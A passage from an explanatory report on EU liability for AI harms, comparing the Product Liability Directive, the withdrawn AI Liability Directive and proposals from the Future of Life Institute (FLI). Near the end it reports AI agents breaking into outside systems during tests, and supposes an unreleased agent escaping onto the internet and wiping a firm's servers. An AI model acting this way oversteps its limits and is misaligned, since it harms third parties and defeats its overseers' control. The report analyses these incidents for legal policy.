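Claimants can recover all the material losses that follow from covered damage, such as lost income after an injury. They can recover compensation for pain and suffering only as far as national law allows, so the amount will still vary by country. Owners of lost data may recover nothing if they have a free backup. Leaks of personal data remain a matter for data protection law.

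Of the non-material harms Boine wanted to add in 2021, the PLD lists only data loss, though environmental damage may qualify if it harms someone's property or health.

The PLD also drops the 500-euro threshold and, according to the chart *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, the financial ceiling on liability. This meets Boine's concern about small losses to many people where an AI system deletes their files or damages their belongings. But if a pricing algorithm overcharges each of them by €20, they still have no claim under the PLD, because the loss is purely financial.

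The PLD covers only damage suffered by natural persons. Their heirs or insurers can take over a claim, and a representative can sue for a group of them, which makes small claims more practical. National law decides whether relatives can claim for their own losses. Companies cannot claim for their own losses under the PLD, although they could have done so under the AILD.

### Who would sue over a faked election recording?

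FLI also wanted compensation for harm to society. Fernandez gave the example of a deepfake audio recording that appeared two days before Slovakia's 2023 election. In it, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Fernandez wrote that nobody had suffered material damage, but that the recording had manipulated the democratic process and eroded public trust.

It is hard to see who could have claimed compensation for this. The party leader might sue over damage to his reputation, but that would cover only the harm to him. His party might claim for lost seats or funding, if it could prove that the recording changed enough votes. Voters could say that someone had deceived them, but that harm has no obvious price. Paying three million voters €10 each would cost the defendant €30 million, and paying them €100 each would cost €300 million. Fernandez did not suggest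 an amount or a way to calculate one.

Fernandez suggested that societal claims could use the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets qualified bodies sue on behalf of consumers. But a voter who hears a fake recording is not obviously acting as a consumer. The AILD's definition of a claimant would not have helped either, because it covered only injured people, those who had taken over their rights, and those acting on their behalf. She proposed adding systemic harm to the recoverable losses without changing who could claim.

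Her concern is reasonable, because many small harms can add up to a large one, and if no individual has enough reason to sue, the developer never pays for it. But she borrowed the idea of systemic risk from the Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to assess and reduce such risks. Platforms that don't can be fined even if there is no individual victim. A liability rule for elections would at least have to name a public body that could sue and a cost it could recover, such as the cost of repeating the vote, but FLI proposed neither.

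### FLI's two cases

The health chatbot and the credit-scoring system, both examples from FLI's 2022 paper, show how much depends on the type of loss. The comparison here assumes that the chatbot is a general-purpose system outside the AI Act's high-risk category and that its replies lead a patient to injure herself. It also assumes that the credit-scoring system, which is high-risk, gives a woman a worse score because of her sex.

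| Case | Rules | What the claimant must prove | Is the loss recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1985 Directive | Injury, defect and causal link, and that the software is a product | Yes, if the software counts as a product |
| Chatbot | AILD | Fault, and that the reply caused the injury. The court may presume that the fault led to the reply | Yes, under national law |
| Chatbot | PLD | Injury, defect and causal link, with presumptions available for the last two | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
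| Chatbot | FLI's 2022 scheme | Injury, and that the chatbot caused it | Yes, including non-material harm |
| Credit scoring | 1985 Directive | No claim available | No |
| Credit scoring | AILD | Fault, and that the score caused the loss. The court may order disclosure and presume that the fault led to the score | Depends on national law |
| Credit scoring | PLD | No claim available | No |
| Credit scoring | FLI's 2022 scheme | Discrimination, and that the system caused it | Yes |

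The patient has an advantage over many victims of AI, because the conversation shows what the system did. If a chatbot for patients encourages self-harm, she could argue that this is an obvious malfunction, and a court that agreed would presume a defect. It would be harder to prove that she would not have injured herself anyway. The AILD's presumption would not have helped, because it did not cover the link between the chatbot's reply and her injury. Under the PLD, the court can presume causation if the injury is typical of the defect. FLI did not propose such a presumption for strict liability in 2022, so on causation the PLD could be better for the patient than FLI's own scheme.

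The developer might also argue that the chatbot's advice is information, which the PLD's recitals say is not a product. The patient could answer that software produced the advice, and that the same recital recognises that software can cause damage when it runs. Under the AILD, the developer could have pointed to a recital that excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI system had only given advice. That recital may have been meant for a doctor who consults an AI system, but its wording could also describe a patient who follows a chatbot's suggestion.

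That recital would have been a more serious obstacle for the loan applicant. If a bank employee had looked at the score and then refused the loan, the applicant might have had no claim under the AILD. If the refusal had been automatic, she could have requested the training data and used it to show a breach of the AI Act. Her loss might have been the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere. On a €20,000 loan at 9% instead of 6%, that is about €600 in the first year.

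Under strict liability, she would not have had to prove that the developer was careless, but she would still have had to prove that the system treated her worse because she is a woman. She would need the data on other applicants that Boine described, so disclosure would help her more. Hacker also opposed strict liability for credit scoring, but for a different reason. A credit-scoring system has to turn some people down even when it works properly, whereas a driverless car should not injure anyone. He would have kept strict liability for systems like the car and given loan applicants rebuttable presumptions. FLI could reply that its rule would compensate people only for unlawful discrimination, but a court would then have to decide which refusals were unlawful.

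The applicant has other options under existing law. EU discrimination law already reverses the burden of proof once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant has no right to the other side's information, though a court may take a refusal into account. The applicant could also claim under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the lender broke that law in handling her data. Article 82 covers non-material damage, and Arpali (2026), in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages*, reports that the harm no longer has to reach a minimum level of seriousness. But a breach does not automatically lead to compensation, and courts are still working out how to distinguish damage from mere inconvenience and what evidence a claimant needs.

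## Why the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, and what law applies now

### From proposal to withdrawal

The Commission published its two liability proposals on the same day in September 2022. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the PLD on 23 October 2024, but the AILD never reached a vote in the parliamentary committee responsible for it.

The AI Act caused much of the delay. The AILD relied on the Act's definitions and duties, so Parliament suspended its discussions until the Act was finished, according to Parliament's file on the proposal. In July 2024 the Commission sent a version updated to match the Act's wording. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in Parliament, had also led Parliament's 2020 request for strict liability.

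Voss's legal affairs committee had asked for a further impact study, which Parliament's research service published on 19 September 2024. Its author was Philipp Hacker, the law professor who had called the Commission's approach half-hearted. He proposed extending the AILD to software and to general-purpose and other "high-impact" AI systems. This was the closest the AILD came to FLI's position on general-purpose AI. He also discussed mixing fault-based with strict liability, and recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state.

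Parliament's internal market committee, by contrast, called the directive premature and unnecessary in an opinion published in May 2025, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) cites a press report that the same committee voted that month to keep working on the rules. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Parliament's own file is probably more reliable.

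By then the Commission had announced, in its work programme of 11 February 2025, that it would withdraw the proposal. Three weeks before that announcement, Voss had asked for public comments and published a timetable running into 2026. The Commission confirmed the decision at a meeting on 16 July and published the formal notice on 6 October, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a post on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law.

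### Why the Commission gave up

The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach.

There is good evidence that governments were reluctant to support the directive. Nannini describes France as leading the opposition. By October 2024 France was telling the other governments that it saw no justification for the proposal and that it could do more harm than good. Austria, Belgium and Czechia also had reservations, and Czechia pointed out that nobody had produced court cases showing a need for the law. Croatia, the Netherlands and Sweden were more sympathetic but still found the text too complex.

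Disclosure of evidence caused the most discussion. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania said they had nothing comparable to the AILD's rule that people could request evidence before suing. The same governments were finishing the PLD at the time, which also has a disclosure rule but leaves requests before a lawsuit to national law. More of them might therefore have accepted a narrower AILD.

But reluctance alone does not explain the timing. Parliament had not yet adopted a position, so it had not started negotiating with the Council. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing work on the directive. The Commission could have waited, as it often does with stalled proposals.

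The Commission probably withdrew the AILD because its priorities had changed. Ursula von der Leyen had begun her second term as Commission president with a programme of simplifying EU law. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, promised to "cut red tape". According to Nannini, the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, was publicly defending the AILD on the day his colleagues decided to drop it. That suggests the Commission was divided and the supporters of simplification won.

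Voss blamed lobbying by big technology companies. He told the IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals that also publishes news, that the companies were "terrified" of being held accountable and that the Commission had given in to them. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the withdrawal, which shows that the industry got what it wanted but not that its lobbying was decisive. Voss offered no direct evidence that it was.

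The argument that American pressure led to the withdrawal rests mostly on timing. US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology regulation at the Paris summit on 11 February, the day the Commission adopted its work programme. His speech can hardly have caused the decision, because officials must have prepared it beforehand, and France had objected to the AILD before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. The new US administration may still have made the Commission less willing to defend a law that was already unpopular. EU officials denied giving in to the United States.

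Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote to the Commission on 7 April 2025 asking for a new proposal. They said negotiators had left important safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the AILD would cover them. If so, the withdrawal also undid part of the compromise behind the AI Act.

### Twenty-seven national regimes

Nannini argues that the withdrawal will make the law more complicated for business. Claims over discrimination, privacy and other harms outside the PLD now depend on 27 national regimes with different rules on fault, evidence and compensation. A start-up that expands from Spain into Germany and Poland has to pay for legal advice in each country. A large American company can spread that cost over far more revenue, so Nannini thinks a decision meant to help European firms will favour their bigger competitors.

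The point about fixed legal costs is sound, but the AILD left most questions to national law, so it would have removed only some of the differences, and a firm would still have needed advice in all 27 countries.

Nannini's cost figures also support the argument only weakly. A main one is an estimate that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, reduced company profits by 8.1% on average. The GDPR is a single regulation that applies throughout the EU, so the estimate is better evidence of what a common rule can cost than of what 27 different ones would.

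It is also uncertain how much the national differences matter to victims. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that they do not usually lead to "massive differences in terms of outcome". Nannini himself mentions an argument that national courts may reach results similar to the AILD's without it, because EU law requires effective remedies for breaches of EU rules such as the AI Act. That would take years of litigation, and courts in different countries might disagree.

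Parliament received a more ambitious proposal on 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission had confirmed the withdrawal. In a study for the legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini, a legal scholar, concluded that neither the PLD nor the AILD dealt adequately with high-risk AI. He recommended strict liability, possibly in a regulation, for the companies that provide or use such systems. As Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, summarised it, the scheme would have these features:

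- A company could not escape liability by proving that it had been careful. It could plead force majeure and, potentially, the claimant's own reckless behaviour.
- The development risk defence would not apply.
- The law would not limit compensation to listed types of damage or cap the amount.
- The claimant and defendant would exchange some information, but the scheme would need no special disclosure rules, since nobody would have to prove fault.

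Bertolini argued that these companies are better placed than individual victims to investigate incidents and recover money from manufacturers, because they serve many users. His scheme resembles half of what FLI requested in 2022. It would cover the credit-scoring system in FLI's example, but would cover a general-purpose chatbot only if its use made it high-risk. In 2023, however, FLI had already shifted to asking for strict liability mainly for general-purpose systems.

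### Which countries have passed the new rules

Each member state has to pass its own law to implement the PLD, a step called transposition, by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes the state of transposition in late summer.

| Progress by late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
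| First steps, but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the law had passed that week. Other parliaments may also have finished during the autumn, since the Dutch and Slovak bills were well advanced. Austria will almost certainly be late. Its consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and on 4 December the government still had no bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

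Suppose a company launches a health chatbot in January 2027, and an Austrian patient injures herself by following its advice before Austria has passed its law implementing the PLD. She cannot rely on the PLD itself against the company, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties. Unless parliament later backdates the new law, an Austrian court would have to apply the existing product liability act, which implements the 1985 Directive, and interpret it in line with the PLD as far as the wording allows. The court could probably treat the chatbot as a product. Reading the PLD's new presumptions into the old act would be much harder, as would ignoring the act's 500-euro threshold if she claimed for damaged property.

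If she lost because of the delay, she could sue the Austrian state. The Court of Justice recognised such claims in *Francovich* (1991), and in *Dillenkofer* (1996) it held that taking no measures to transpose a directive by its deadline is a serious enough breach for a state to be liable. But she would need a second lawsuit, in which she would have to prove that she would have won under the new rules.

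National laws will also differ after transposition, even though the PLD is meant to harmonise them fully. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that have kept the development risk defence in their laws or drafts, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft leaves the defence out, as Finnish law already does, so Finnish claimants would have the rule FLI wanted for the whole EU. Denmark plans to keep a separate rule under which distributors must disprove their own negligence. FLI asked for this reversed burden of proof, but the Danish rule applies to distributors and not to AI developers.

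Courts may not uphold some of the national differences. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than the PLD in their test for when a claimant's difficulties of proof justify a presumption. The PLD does not expressly allow them to vary this test.

### What governs older products

The 1985 Directive continues to govern products put into circulation before 9 December 2026. Claims under it expire ten years after the product goes into circulation, so courts could apply the old rules to new lawsuits until late 2036.

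The cutoff is fairly clear for a physical product. A robot lawnmower that first went on sale in November 2026 comes under the old rules, and one that the factory supplies in January 2027 comes under the new ones. It is harder to apply to software, because a developer may change a chatbot every few weeks without selling a new copy. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the PLD.

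Where product safety law sets no other test, the EU's Product Liability Directive treats a modification as substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. A small security fix would not normally qualify. Replacing the model behind a chatbot with a much more capable one might, but the developer could argue that it had planned for such upgrades from the start.

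### The debate of autumn 2026

Liability became a topic of debate again after AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

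In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, published on 18 October, Jahangir (2026) asked Risto Uuk, FLI's head of European policy and research, about the debate. Uuk said several members of the European Parliament (MEPs), including Voss, Benifei and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, had pointed to gaps in the law that the incidents exposed. He said neither the public nor European businesses were "totally protected" when large AI companies ran experiments that could cause harm. He was partly relaying the MEPs' argument, but his concern for businesses also matches FLI's earlier support for letting companies claim under the AILD.

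Four days later, in a plenary debate on global AI governance, Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, defended the withdrawal. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reported him saying that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", and that the AI Act and the PLD already covered certain aspects of liability. His account fits the record of the Council's discussions. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to the simplification drive, which Síkela's account leaves out.

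Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She said that people hold the manufacturer liable if a phone charger explodes, and that AI companies should face the same standard. The Product Liability Directive already treats a defective chatbot much like a defective charger, so her argument for covering testing is stronger than her charger comparison.

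Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. As Benifei had told Jahangir, though, a company can be fined under the Act without anyone being compensated. Kokalari had also led Parliament's work on the amendments that delayed part of the Act. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that they postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay could affect claims under the PLD, because a claimant can't ask a court to presume a defect from the breach of a mandatory safety rule that does not yet apply.

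The centre-right was also divided. Voss, who belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, proposed liability requirements and international inspections of AI modelled on those for nuclear energy.

### Harm from a model that is not yet on the market

The break-ins raise a problem that the PLD's drafters do not seem to have anticipated. Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased agent, which gets out onto the internet and wipes the servers of a small software firm in Lyon. The firm spends €400,000 on repairs.

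The firm has no claim under the PLD because it is not a natural person. One of the firm's customers might have a claim if the servers held the only copy of her family photographs. Even then, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

"Placing on the market" means supplying a product in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, and the developer has not supplied its agent to anyone. "Putting into service" means the first use in the EU, as part of a commercial activity, of a product that has not already been placed on the market. The PLD does not settle whether the developer put the agent into service when the agent acted on the servers in Lyon. The customer could argue that it did, because the PLD's definition of a manufacturer also includes a firm that develops a product for its own use. The developer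 would answer that a test is not yet a use, and that this one took place in California.

The firm can still sue under national fault-based law. If the developer admits that it connected the test to the internet by mistake, negligence may not be hard to prove. It would be much harder to prove if the developer had taken every precaution known at the time and the agent had found a new way out. FLI argues for strict liability because general-purpose systems can have unexpected abilities, and this argument fits the firm's case better than it fits credit scoring. But a strict liability law would help the firm only if it covered companies' losses and applied to systems that had not yet been released.

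The AILD would have helped the firm only in part. A court might have presumed that the developer's fault led the agent to act as it did, but the firm would normally have had to prove that the developer was at fault. The AI Act would have been little help in proving this, because most of its rules do not apply to testing before release. The AILD's disclosure rule would also have been little help unless the agent was high-risk.

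The Commission has been pursuing the incidents through the AI Act. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission's action may lead to fines or safer testing, but not to compensation for the companies that the incidents affected.

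Stanciuc reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears neither to have made a new proposal nor to have ruled one out. On 10 November, in *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), Parliament's liberal group, Renew Europe, still treated the assessment promised in 2025 as open and wanted it to consider how easily families can seek redress when a child suffers harm.
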